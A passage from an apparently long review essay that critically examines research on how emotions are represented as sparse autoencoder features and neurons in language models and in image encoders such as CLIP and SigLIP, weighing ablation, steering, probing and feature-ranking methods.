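1. Discard features that are active on fewer than 1% of the texts, and keep those whose average strength on texts with the emotion is in the top 10%.
2. Ablate each remaining feature and record how much the score of each emotion word changes.
3. Discard features that affect all six words about equally.
4. Ablate the strongest features together, first one, then two, and so on up to 30, and keep the smallest number after which the effect stops growing.

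For the third step, they turned each feature's effects on the six words into shares that add up to 1, and computed the normalised entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₆ log p₆) / log 6

The normalized entropy of a feature's effects is 0 if the feature affects only one emotion word and 1 if it affects all six equally. The researchers kept the group of features with low entropy, but low entropy does not guarantee that a feature is specific to one emotion. A feature with 80% of its effect on fear and 4% on each of the other five emotions has an entropy of 0.46. A feature that affects only anger and disgust, in equal amounts, has a lower entropy of 0.39.

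On average, this left 3.3 features per layer for each emotion. The totals over all layers varied a good deal between emotions, as these averages over models and autoencoders show:

| Emotion | Features in all layers | Average effect of one feature on the word's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 |
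| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 |

Shu and colleagues describe fear and surprise as concentrated, because they have few features with strong effects, and disgust as distributed, because it has many features with weak effects.

The number of features per layer is a better guide than the total, because features in successive layers seem to pass on much the same information. When the researchers ablated the fear features in one layer but restored those in the next selected layer to their normal strengths, they recovered 91% of the lost score on average. For disgust, they recovered 65%.

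Even the number of features per layer depends on the autoencoder. Shu and colleagues tried two of the sparsity settings available for the Gemma 3 autoencoders. In the instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters, they found 20 fear features in total with one setting and 103 with the other. With the second setting, each fear feature had an average effect of 0.20, the weakest of the six emotions. Fear in the same model therefore looks more spread out with the second setting.

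### What happens when the features are removed

In Gemma 2 9B, ablating an emotion's features changed fewer than 20% of the previously correct answers when done in the earliest layer that had such features, and up to about 80% when done in the last layers. The autoencoders had about 16,000 features per layer, so a very small share of them was necessary for most of these answers. But the researchers removed each emotion's features as a group, so the result applies to small groups of features, not single ones.

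Across models, removing features changed the most answers for fear and the fewest for disgust, as expected if fear were concentrated in a few features and disgust distributed across many. Surprise doesn't fit this pattern, because it has a few features with strong individual effects but had the second-lowest rate of changed answers. The models were also worse at recognising surprise than any other emotion, with an average F1 score of 0.32, compared with 0.42 for disgust and at least 0.73 for fear, joy and sadness. An emotion can therefore have a few strong features even if the model doesn't depend on them and recognises the emotion poorly.

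The researchers also ran a version of the addition test that used natural feature strengths. They measured how strongly one emotion's features activated on a text with that emotion, then set the features to those strengths while the model processed a text with a different emotion. Fear features were the most successful at changing the model's answer to their own emotion. Disgust features were the least successful and often changed the answer to anger instead.

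Anger and disgust also had the most features in common. Shu and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that belong to at least one of the two emotions. It averaged 0.12 for anger and disgust. Since anger has about 40 features and disgust about 72, this means they share about 12, and most of their features are separate. But the remaining features tend to be active on the same texts. The average strengths of the two groups had a correlation of 0.48 across texts.

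Some of this overlap may come from the writers rather than the models. A person who writes about a cruel officer can be both angry and disgusted, but each text has only one label. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from overlap in the model's representation.

Joy and disgust also divided into kinds when the researchers grouped texts by their patterns of feature strengths. In some models, joy separated into shared experiences, such as visiting an aquarium with a boyfriend, and achievements, such as getting a university place. Disgust separated into physical revulsion, for example at a spoiled pistachio, and moral or social aversion, for example to a soldier's cruelty. Sadness did not divide clearly, and most of its texts involved some kind of loss.

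The division is rough, since one joy group in Gemma 2 2B contains the aquarium visit but also victories in a race and a video game, which are achievements. The grouping method, k-means, always returns as many groups as the researcher chooses, and people interpreted the groups by reading examples. Still, feature splitting would produce this sort of pattern.

### The emotion or the answer word

All these features come from the last token of a prompt that asks for an emotion word. At that point the model is preparing its answer, so a feature that only raises the score of the word "fear" would pass every step of the selection. It would be active on texts about fear, because "fear" is the right answer for them, and ablating it would change the answer, even if it played no part in working out what the writer felt.

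The results by layer are compatible with this explanation. The features' effects grow towards the last layers, where the model turns its internal state into the next word. If the features passed along a choice of word, restoring features in the next layer would also recover the answer.

Shu and colleagues also tested their steering on three other prompts, and on a smaller set of texts that excluded any text containing a word or phrase closely tied to one label. Steering still improved recognition overall, although it made one model slightly worse on the other prompts. These results suggest that the features don't depend on a few telltale words in the text or on one form of the question. But the answer was always an emotion word, so the tests can't show whether the features represent the emotion or the word.

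The subtypes are some evidence against the explanation that the disgust features only promote the word "disgust". If that were all they did, their strengths would be unlikely to differ between spoiled food and cruelty. A more direct test would be to ask the model to answer with an arbitrary letter, or to measure the same features in the middle of a story that it hasn't been asked to classify. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over whole stories, which avoids this problem for directions.

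### Adding one feature at a time

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, mainly used the addition test, usually adding one feature at a time. They looked for features that would make a model write a scene with a given emotion, using the 27 emotions from Cowen and Keltner's study of videos. They tested one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and one of Gemma 2 9B, each with a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

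In their main search, they used the logit lens to find features whose decoder directions promoted words for each emotion, such as "anger", "fury" and "wrath" for anger. A language model rated how well each candidate's promoted words fitted the emotion. They then steered with the best candidates at various strengths, and five language models judged the resulting scenes, with three votes needed for a pass. For some emotions, they also took candidates from the features most active on scenes they had written themselves.

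In Llama, they found a single feature for 24 of the 27 emotions. These features differ in the words they promote. The one for embarrassment promotes "embarrassment", "shame" and "humiliation". The one for awe promotes "atmospheric" and "feeling", and the one for horror mainly promotes word endings such as "-lessly". So a feature can make a model express an emotion without directly promoting its name, which would be unexpected if these features worked simply by promoting the answer word.

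Several emotions in Llama had more than one such feature. Any one of three features was enough to produce calmness in every scene, so there was no single "calmness feature". Excitement had two features, one of which was closer to anticipation.

Three emotions were harder. The best feature for disgust got 6 of 10 votes, where the others accepted for the same set of emotions got at least 8. Joy and adoration failed with every single feature that the researchers tried, so they tested combinations:

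joy = excitement feature + feature for reverent, grateful first-person writing

adoration = romance feature + the same reverent feature + feature for showing emotions through physical detail

The joy combination received all 15 votes for joy (five judges on each of three scenes), even when the researchers increased the strengths of both features. The excitement feature alone produced excitement, and the reverent feature alone produced only a reverent style. The adoration combination received 12 of 15 votes for adoration and 3 for joy. Without the feature for physical detail, it still received 12 votes for adoration, but votes for joy rose from 3 to 8.

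In Gemma, a single feature produced joy, with 10 of 12 votes, and was also the best candidate for adoration, with 6 of 12. Gemma's dictionary may happen to have one feature for a combination that Llama's dictionary splits between two, just as a wide dictionary can have one feature for blue squares while a narrow one has separate features for blue and square. If so, the difference in the number of features would come from the dictionaries. Alternatively, the models themselves may differ, or the search in Llama may have missed a joy feature.

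### Strict and forced-choice judging

Whether joy and adoration need combinations also depends on the question put to the judges. The results above for disgust, joy and adoration come from a strict yes-or-no question, which asks whether the scene primarily expresses the emotion. Presa and de Oliveira also used a forced choice, in which each judge picks one emotion from a list of 15, and a lenient question, which asks whether the scene could plausibly evoke the emotion. The list contains the 15 emotions that were not among the 12 they had studied first. Their totals for these 15 were:

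| Question | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scene primarily express the emotion? | 14, two of them with combinations | 3 |
| Which of 15 emotions does it express? | 15 | 11 |
| Could it plausibly evoke the emotion? | 13 | 11 |

The rows differ in the strengths and features tested as well as in the question. For the later tests in Gemma, the researchers tried more strengths, and for the forced choice they also tried features for first-person styles of writing. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower forced-choice totals of 9 for Llama and 8 for Gemma, which seem to count only the features originally selected for an emotion.

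Under forced choice, a single feature is enough to produce disgust in Llama, and another is enough to produce adoration. The disgust feature is the one most closely tied to an AI assistant's way of describing itself, as in "As a language model, I". The adoration feature normally produces autobiographical writing, such as memories of post-war Detroit. It would be strange to say that either feature represents the emotion it produced.

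The list of options helps to explain such results. It leaves out anger because anger was among the earlier 12. A judge who reads an indignant scene therefore can't answer "anger" and may well choose "disgust", the emotion that Shu and colleagues' models most often confused with anger. The list also leaves out excitement, amusement and satisfaction, so the judge can't choose the emotions closest to joy instead of joy itself. Presa and de Oliveira report that single features could also produce joy in Llama under forced choice.

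The forced-choice results overstate how specific some of the features are, but the strict question's result of 3 probably understates what single features can do in Gemma. Gemma's steered scenes tended to suggest emotions through images and actions, while Llama's used emotion words nearly twice as often. A judge may not accept that a scene "primarily" expresses nostalgia if it mostly describes a kitchen. Agreement between judges on Gemma's scenes was only 0.28 for the strict question, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the lenient question.

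Under both rules, one feature can produce most of these emotions in Llama. The claim that joy and adoration require several features does not hold under both rules. It depends on the strict question and on which features the researchers searched. Their deeper search for these two emotions covered only the 30 candidates with the best logit-lens scores. Among 131,000 features, it could easily have missed one that produces joy without promoting the right words, as the horror feature does for horror.

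### Few scenes and no human judges

Each result in this catalogue rests on two to seven scenes. Presa and de Oliveira argue that chance can't explain the passes, since judges who picked at random from 15 emotions would reach a majority for the right one in only about 0.3% of scenes. But random judging is not the likeliest way to get a false pass. A feature that produces the emotion only half the time would pass on two scenes out of two with a probability of 25%. If a researcher tried two such features at four strengths each, and the eight attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 90%:

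1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90

This matters less for the strongest results, horror and satisfaction, which each passed on all seven scenes. A feature that worked half the time would do that less than 1% of the time. Most of the Gemma features were tested on two scenes, so that catalogue is better treated as a list of candidates.

All the judges were language models, and no human checked their answers. Some features passed on text that a human reader would probably reject. Gemma's envy feature passed under forced choice at a strength so high that the model produced words for envy but no coherent scene. In Llama, a feature chosen at random passed as "confusion" on six of seven scenes because steering with it made the text incoherent.

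The catalogue also contains almost no results on the other tests. The feature that produces an emotion may differ from the one that detects it, and Presa and de Oliveira found that some features highly active on scenes of boredom or confusion did not produce those emotions. They did not measure whether Llama's anger feature, for example, is active on most angry texts and on nothing else.

### Why a union of features is not a count

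Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a far higher number in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. Their English "emotion space" for Gemma 2 9B contains 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or about half, but this does not mean that emotions need that many.

To build the space, the researchers took 26 of Cowen and Keltner's emotions and used a word-association database to find words that people connect with each. For each emotion, they chose up to ten words whose features most resembled those of the emotion's name. They then collected every feature that was active on at least one of these words. This gave 986 features for fear, and merging the sets for all 26 emotions gave the 8,249 features in the space.

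A single word activates many features that have nothing to do with emotion. "Terror" might activate features for nouns, words that begin with T, horror films and political violence, and a union includes them all. The total grows with the list because each new word can add features but can't remove any. Wu and colleagues note that the size of the space depends closely on the number of words. Ten words for furniture would also produce a large union, but that wouldn't mean the concept of furniture needs hundreds of features.

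Probing with the best *k* features looks for the smallest set that can perform a task, whereas a union includes every feature that was ever involved. If most emotions have sets as large as the 986 features for fear, those sets must also overlap heavily, because 26 sets with no overlap would need about 25,600 features, more than the dictionary has.

The space contains information about emotion. Features in both the English and the Chinese space predicted people's valence and arousal ratings of thousands of words about as well as the whole dictionary of features did, while features in neither space did worse. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a feature that stayed inactive on all the emotion words may rarely be active on single words of any kind. Features collected from the same number of furniture words would be a fairer comparison.

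For steering, Wu and colleagues used much smaller sets of features, reducing the set for fear from 986 to 45. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a table of feature strengths into a few recurring patterns, and kept the features that contributed most. For the six basic emotions, they used about 40 features each in Gemma and about 4 in Llama. They added these features' directions while the model wrote sentences around neutral words such as "conduct". As they increased the strength, a separate emotion classifier gave higher scores to the intended emotion.

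About four features were therefore enough to make Llama's sentences express a basic emotion. This is an upper limit on the number needed, since their combined effect doesn't show that all of them were necessary. Presa and de Oliveira got similar effects from one feature in another layer of a similar model.

Selecting features can also produce a result that looks striking but follows from the selection alone. Suppose that stories about grief activate features 1, 2 and 3, and stories about joy activate features 2, 3 and 4. If we keep only the features exclusive to each emotion, grief has feature 1 and joy has feature 4, so they share no features. Any two emotions would give the same result, however much their original features overlapped.

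An informal experiment on the small model Gemma 3 1B did this for 12 emotions, and its main reported finding was zero overlap between them. Before the selection, the feature strengths for different emotions had cosine similarities of about 0.95 to 0.99, so most of what the autoencoder represented was common to all of them. The experiment also used only two stories per emotion, so a feature could have counted as exclusive to sadness just because one sad story was set in a hospital.

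### Single features and labelled directions

If one feature captured an emotion well, it should perform about as well as a direction computed from labelled examples. The direction has an advantage because it is fitted to the labels and can use the whole activation, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Even so, a large gap in performance would mean that the best single feature leaves out much of what the model represents about the concept.

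*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark developed mainly at Stanford University, compared single features with directions computed as a difference between averages, using 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It scored detection by the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The directions scored about 0.94, and single features chosen by their labels scored about 0.70. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised its score above 0.9, so much of the gap came from unreliable feature labels. For steering, asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked better than adding either features or directions.

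*AxBench* took its concepts from machine-written feature labels, so each concept had at least a nominal feature of its own, which should favour single features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results for a broader concept, harmful intent in users' requests. A probe on the best single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features did well on requests similar to the training examples but clearly worse on requests from other sources. A probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect on both.

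Harmful intent resembles an emotion in that it takes many forms and often no particular word reveals it. We would expect the drop on requests from other sources if the 20 features covered the situations in the training set but not the concept in general. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for features over ordinary methods.

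The choice of feature seems to matter a great deal for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that change the output, and found that the two groups seldom overlap. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, and nearly as effective as methods that use labelled examples. Presa and de Oliveira similarly found that the best features for producing an emotion were often different from those most active on it.

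Shu and colleagues compared steering emotions with features and with directions. For the features, they learned a multiplier for each selected feature, so that weak disgust features, for example, could be amplified. For the directions, they added one for each emotion at a learned strength. The average F1 score over the six emotions was 0.60 without steering, about 0.66 with the directions and 0.70 with the features. The directions also interfered more with ordinary text prediction in some models.

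The order was reversed on EmoEvent, a dataset not used in training. The directions scored higher in five of the seven models and the features in one, with a tie in the other. The features also had more freedom, because the researchers tuned over a hundred multipliers across many layers for them, but six strengths in a single layer for the directions. The features' better result on the main dataset therefore came from adjusting many of them together, and is no reason to expect that any one feature could replace the direction for its emotion.

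## Emotions as combinations of features in models of images and text

Language models learn from text full of emotion words. The image encoders in CLIP and SigLIP, a later Google model of the same kind, receive only pixels, but they can still learn emotion concepts because their training pairs pictures with captions. It is hard to tell whether they represent an emotion with one feature or many, because pictures that share an emotion often share places and objects too.

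### What captions teach an image encoder

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million captioned pictures. Training adjusts both so that a picture's embedding matches the embedding of its own caption better than those of other captions. Suppose a picture of a tearful person beside a coffin has the caption "a grieving family". The image encoder has to produce an embedding that matches this caption better than one like "a peaceful afternoon", but it could use either the tearful face or the coffin to do so, because training doesn't specify which part of the picture to use.

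Training rewards the encoder for recognising whatever usually accompanies an emotion word, whether or not anyone in the picture feels the emotion. The encoder can therefore learn to match emotion words without using facial expressions.

Two studies suggest that image encoders carry a lot of emotional information that doesn't come from faces. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, used the activations of 180 vision models to predict how people rated photographs for valence, arousal and beauty. The best CLIP model accounted for 87% of the explainable variance, which excludes variance due to disagreement between raters, and the best model trained on images alone accounted for 73%. CLIP was trained on far more images, but models trained with captions kept an advantage when the researchers controlled for training data and architecture.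 In one of the two photograph collections, models trained to recognise objects predicted ratings of scenes better than ratings of people (average correlations of 0.76 versus 0.61).

For the preprint *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026), Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues collected 1,544 photographs of rooms, streets and other built spaces, and about 120 ratings of each from Japanese adults. The photographs contained no text or people, so a model could not rely on faces to predict the ratings. A linear model on CLIP's embeddings predicted 86.5% of the variance in valence and 80.7% in arousal on photographs it had not seen.

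Both results show that CLIP's embeddings contain information that predicts valence, but not that CLIP has a feature for valence. The predictions could depend on the type of place in each photograph. Yonekura and colleagues also estimated each photograph's valence by averaging the ratings of the five photographs with the most similar embeddings, and these estimates correlated with the actual ratings at 0.91. An encoder could produce this result without representing pleasantness if it put derelict buildings near other derelict buildings and living rooms near other living rooms.

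### Emotion neurons in CLIP

Before researchers used sparse autoencoders on CLIP, they studied its original neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models and found dozens of neurons that responded to emotions. One responded to smiles and to pictures of the word "joy". Another responded to surprised people, even with most of the face hidden, and to the written slang "OMG!". A neuron for creativity responded to art studios.

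A single neuron can respond to an emotion in several forms, including some without a face. For other neurons, representing an emotion was only a secondary role. One that responded mainly to jails helped to represent "persecuted", and one that responded to question marks helped to represent "curious".

English has many more emotion words than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can match pictures to the rarer words as well. Goh and colleagues proposed that it does this by adding neurons together. Their starting point was an approximate formula for how well a picture matches a text:

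score = (x_image · W x_text) / (‖x_image‖ ‖x_text‖)

Here x_image lists the values of the image neurons, x_text is the text embedding, and W is a table of weights that connects the two. For a fixed text, W x_text gives each image neuron a weight that measures how much it raises or lowers the score.

The researchers computed these weights for three prompts per emotion word, such as "i am feeling jealous", using words from a psychologist's chart of feelings. They then fitted a sparse logistic regression, a classifier with a penalty that leaves most neurons out, to tell the emotion words apart by their weights. Finally, they removed by hand any neurons that responded to pairs of letters or words instead of meanings. Three of the resulting sums, written without their weights, are:

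jealous = success + grumpy

bored = relaxed + grumpy

intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

### What the sums do and do not establish

The penalty in the fitting procedure guarantees short sums by removing neurons that add little. The procedure also selects neurons that help to distinguish one word from the others on the chart, so it can miss some that represent the emotion. If a neuron for unhappiness contributed equally to "lonely", "jealous" and "bored", it would not help tell them apart, and the regression could drop it from all three.

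The sums may not be unique either. Each word had only three prompts, while the layer has thousands of neurons, so other sets of neurons could probably separate the words just as well. When two neurons carry similar information, a sparse regression often keeps one and drops the other, and which one it keeps can depend on small details of the data.

A sum also doesn't require all its parts to be present. Suppose the "success" and "grumpy" neurons each have a weight of 1 for "jealous". A picture of a runner-up scowling at a winner might give each neuron a value of 2, for a total of 4. A picture of a trophy would get the same total if it gave the success neuron a value of 4 and the grumpy neuron 0. The formula also divides by the length of the vector of all neuron values, but that vector includes thousands of other neurons, so the two scores would still be close.

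Goh and colleagues also took the top neuron in each sum, artificially raised its value on a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word increased. This is causal evidence that the neuron affects the score. The check didn't test the other neurons in the sum, or whether pictures with high values on all of them look jealous to people.

Some sums include neurons for things outside the emotion's definition. "Powerful" includes a neuron for lightning, and "embarrassed" includes one for the years 2000 to 2012. The researchers treat the neuron for overweight people in "confident" and the one for Asian culture in "pressured" as signs of spurious correlations. A neuron can therefore help CLIP match pictures to an emotion word because its subject is associated with that word in the captions.

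The researchers also factorised the full set of emotion weights into a few recurring patterns, using the method Wu and colleagues later applied to language models. With two patterns, they roughly recovered valence and arousal. With seven, they got something close to a standard list of emotions, except that an affection-related group replaced disgust. They chose the number of patterns themselves, so neither result shows how many units CLIP uses for emotions.

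The researchers could not write every concept as a sum of meaningful neurons. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no neat combination such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated shape.

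### Averaging features over labelled photographs

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for such directions. In *Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*, part of a blog series, one developer used an autoencoder to search SigLIP for emotion features. The work is unreviewed and most of its results are pictures rather than measurements, but its steps are clear enough to examine.

The developer started with SigLIP's embedding of each picture, a list of 1,152 numbers. An autoencoder that someone else had trained on 210 million pictures from Reddit then turned each embedding into feature strengths. Its dictionary has 262,144 features, about 228 for every number in the embedding, and a TopK rule keeps 128 of them active on each picture. We expect a lot of feature splitting in a dictionary this wide. The blog includes no MonoSemanticity scores for the features, so the evidence that each has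 one meaning comes from looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly.

The blog also includes sample code for such an autoencoder, in which each feature's encoder weights are the same as its decoder direction. If the trained autoencoder works this way, its encoder can't subtract the overlap between features, unlike the encoder in the earlier example of sadness and funerals. Features for things that often occur with sadness could then make a sadness feature look stronger than it should, and the sadness feature could do the same to them.

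To connect features with emotions, the developer used the EMOTIC dataset. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes its 23,571 photographs, which show 34,320 people labeled by apparent emotion. The researchers grouped about 400 emotion words into 26 categories that they thought people could tell apart in a picture, including sadness, peace and esteem. Paid annotators saw one person at a time in a red box, with the surroundings visible, and selected every category that seemed to apply. Most photographs had one annotator, because only the validation and test sets received extra ones.

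These labels record what an annotator thinks someone in the picture feels, whereas the ratings in the two studies of valence and arousal record how viewers respond. The two can differ. Kosti and colleagues point out that a photograph of an athlete who lost a match may please a fan of the other team. The labels also depend on the setting by design, because annotators used it to judge the emotion. Some photographs came from internet searches that combined places and activities with emotion words, which could strengthen the link between an emotion and its typical settings.

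For each label, the developer averaged the strength of each of the 262,144 features over the photographs with that label. The cosine similarity between these averages and a picture's feature strengths measures how well the picture fits the label. The developer used the similarities to rank Reddit pictures and to predict the labels of EMOTIC's test photographs, with results described as reasonable but not state of the art.

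These were the five highest-ranking features for two of the labels, in order, as the developer described them:

| Peace | Sadness |
|---|---|
| People tanning their legs on a beach | American pallbearers carrying veterans' caskets |
| People passed out on couches | Ghana's "dancing pallbearers" |
| Black-and-white photographs of older people on benches | Obituary photographs |
| Priests delivering sermons | Safari animals fighting |
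| Bikes | Pallbearers from other countries |

None of these features represents peace or sadness in general. Three of the five sadness features are for pallbearers, which looks like feature splitting. The developer concludes that the features reflect cultural associations, mostly Western ones, and do not represent emotion neutrally.

The feature descriptions come from Reddit pictures, but EMOTIC photographs determined the ranking. For example, an EMOTIC photograph of someone napping on a sofa could have the label "peace" and moderately activate the "passed out on couches" feature, even if the Reddit pictures that activate the feature most strongly show drunk people.

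### Why averages always contain many features

In a follow-up, *Emotion Bias in Vision-Language Models*, the developer claims that because emotions are so fundamental to human experience, an adequate representation of one "must be composed using lots of monosemantic features". The follow-up's main example is a feature for "esteem" that responds to male leaders. The claim may be true, but the averages do not support it, because they would contain many features no matter how SigLIP represented emotions.

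Even if SigLIP had one sadness feature that was active on every sad photograph and on nothing else, each sad photograph would still have 127 other active features, for things such as hospitals, rain, children and dark clothes. The average over 1,000 sad photographs could then have as many as 127,001 entries above zero, only one of which would represent sadness. Averaging photographs of people wearing hats would give a similarly long list.

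The averages can also be turned back into an ordinary direction. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, applying it to the average strengths f̄ᵢ gives the average of the reconstructions:

average of x̂ = c + f̄₁d₁ + f̄₂d₂ + …

The list of averages is therefore much like the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues computed from stories, but expressed in features. It has the same limitation as the grief direction in the invented models A and B, where the average was the same whether one feature or three produced it.

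Ranking the features is more informative than counting them, since a perfect sadness feature ought to be near the top. But a feature's average strength is the share of photographs on which it is active multiplied by its typical strength there, so a rare, strong feature can outrank a common, weak one. Here is an invented example:

| | People | Military pallbearers | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on sad photographs | 95% | 5% | 90% |
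| Active on all photographs | 95% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Strength when active | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Average on sad photographs | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average on sad minus average on all | 0 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Share of sad minus share of all | 0 | 4.8 points | 78 points |

A plain average ranks "people" first, although that feature is unrelated to sadness. In an earlier post, *Interpretable Emotional Intelligence*, the developer subtracted features that other emotions also activate. This removes "people" from the example but still ranks pallbearers above sadness. The order changes only if we compare how often the features are active. The developer ranked features this way in *Emotional Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, an older collection based on an autoencoder trained on 1 million pictures.

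A general sadness feature may be missing from the top five because of how the features were ranked. Other possible explanations are that narrow features have absorbed it, or that its strength is usually too low for it to be among the 128 that TopK keeps. In the earlier post, the developer acknowledges that the top five features are not necessarily the most representative. The accuracy test used the whole list of averages, so it can't show whether five features would have done as well as five thousand. Probing with only the best *k* features would show how many are needed.

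### Whether pallbearers are part of sadness

Even a feature that reliably ranks high for sadness may represent an occasion for sadness, such as a funeral, and not the emotion itself. A feature for coffins, for example, could be a good sign of sadness without being part of the concept. It could also be active on clips of Ghana's dancing pallbearers, which became an internet meme that people mostly shared as a joke. If it is active on them because of the coffin, it is responding to a kind of event, whatever the people in the clips feel.

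The developer could reply that this separates an emotion too sharply from the situations in which people feel it. Someone who didn't know that people grieve at funerals would have a poor understanding of grief. If emotion concepts are built from varied instances, as Barrett argues, then knowledge of funerals, obituaries and empty chairs could make up much of the concept. The reply is stronger for a model such as SigLIP, which has never felt sad and learned the word only by matching pictures with captions. If a pallbearer feature helps it match pictures with the word "sad", it is hard to say what more the feature would have to do to count as part of the model's concept.

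I think this reply shows that features for occasions can belong to an emotion concept, but it sets a condition that the blog does not test.

To represent an emotion, the feature would have to affect how well pictures match emotion words, as the top neurons did when Goh and colleagues raised their activity on a blank image. Frequent activity on photographs labelled "sadness" isn't enough, because a feature for dark clothes could also be active on many of those photographs.

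The reply also doesn't justify the word "must". Colour is fundamental to human experience too, yet Goh and colleagues found a single neuron that responded to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". They also found a happiness neuron that responded to both smiles and words. These neurons were in a different model, so they don't show that SigLIP has a single feature for sadness, but they do show that we can't infer how many units a concept needs from its importance.

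Another gap is that the developer selected features using only pictures. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites earlier research that trained autoencoders on CLIP's shared space for images and text and found that most features were active only on images or only on text. A sadness feature found in photographs may therefore be inactive on the sentence "I miss her", and the model could have a separate feature for sadness in text. Researchers could check this in CLIP, SigLIP and two other models using the autoencoders that Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues released with *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025).

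Peer-reviewed research on speech offers a closer model for the missing causal test than research on images does. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to emotions in three models that process speech. They compared four ways of selecting the neurons, then changed the neurons' values while the models were recognising emotions. The effects were specific to each emotion and stronger interventions had larger effects, but the neurons transferred only partly from one dataset to another. The equivalent test for the pallbearer features would be to set them to zero and see whether SigLIP still matches "sad" with photographs that contain no coffin.

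## A feature labelled esteem that responds to male leaders

The "esteem" example in *Emotion Bias in Vision-Language Models* is harder to judge than the pallbearers because the paper concludes that the feature "conflates esteem with masculine authority and institutional power". The feature, number 61207, ranks highest for EMOTIC's "esteem" label, and its strongest Reddit pictures show male world leaders and politicians.

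However, a feature that responds only to male leaders might not represent esteem at all. In that case, the feature is mislabelled rather than a mixture of concepts. Which reading is correct depends on what the feature responds to, and the developer's posts are inconsistent about that.

### Conflicting descriptions of feature 61207

The earlier post, *Interpretable Emotional Intelligence*, also names 61207 as the feature most associated with esteem, but describes it as groups of men from television and film. Later, the post describes the top esteem feature as men in positions of power and lists the groups from television and film third.

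| | Earlier post | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 61207 | Groups of men from television and film | Male world leaders and politicians |
| Top esteem feature | Male CEOs and politicians | Feature 61207 |
| Third esteem feature | Groups of men from sitcoms such as *Modern Family* | Bridges |
| Autoencoder | 65,000 features, trained by the developer | "210M SAE" |

A feature's number is only its position in a list. Training normally starts from random weights, so feature 61207 in one autoencoder is unrelated to feature 61207 in another. If the posts used different autoencoders, and the larger one had the 262,144 features that the developer reports elsewhere, the chance that their top esteem features would share a number is about 1 in 262,144.

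It is much more likely that the developer carried the number or the pictures over from one post to the other, or used one autoencoder for both and described the feature differently. The number could come from either dictionary, but only about a quarter of the features in the larger one have numbers below 65,000. This is slight evidence that it came from the smaller dictionary, where the developer linked it to television casts.

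A reader cannot tell from the number alone which feature to load to repeat the analysis, so the claim about male leaders depends on the pictures in the later post.

### What the two autoencoders show about width

The later post compares the "210M" autoencoder with a "1M-feature" one, which the developer calls smaller. According to *Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*, 210 million is the number of Reddit pictures used in training. The 1 million also seems to be a count of pictures rather than features, since *Emotional Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents features from an autoencoder trained on 1 million Reddit images. With SigLIP's embeddings of 1,152 numbers, a dictionary of 210 million features would need about 242 billion encoder weights, compared with 302 million for the dictionary of 262,144 features.

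In the 1M autoencoder, the esteem feature still responds to groups of men, but characters from television and film come before political leaders. The developer suggests that this reflects what is common on Reddit. The developer also treats the difference as an example of feature splitting and concludes that larger autoencoders uncover more specific stereotypes.

Showing this would require two dictionaries that differ only in width. These differ by a factor of 210 in the number of training pictures, and the developer gives no width for the one trained on 1 million. Their features also seem to be ranked differently, by average strength in one and by frequency in the other. Changing the ranking rule can put a different feature first even if the dictionary stays the same, as in the invented example of pallbearers and sadness.

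The earlier post is also evidence against splitting as the explanation. Its dictionary of 65,000 features had one feature for male CEOs and politicians and another for the sitcom casts. If this dictionary belongs to the "smaller" autoencoder in the comparison, that autoencoder had already separated the two kinds of picture.

The developer also claims that larger autoencoders have more monosemantic features, citing Anthropic's work on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* provides more direct evidence for image models. In it, Pach and colleagues name sparsity and width as the strongest influences on monosemanticity. But they studied other autoencoders, so their result can't show that width caused the difference between these two.

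The comparison suggests that two separately trained autoencoders both connect EMOTIC's esteem photographs with pictures of men, so the connection is less likely to be an accident of one training run. To learn how width affects the features, one would train dictionaries of several widths on the same embeddings and rank their features by the same rule. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five dictionary-learning methods in this way, using SigLIP and three other models.

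### Esteem, status and power

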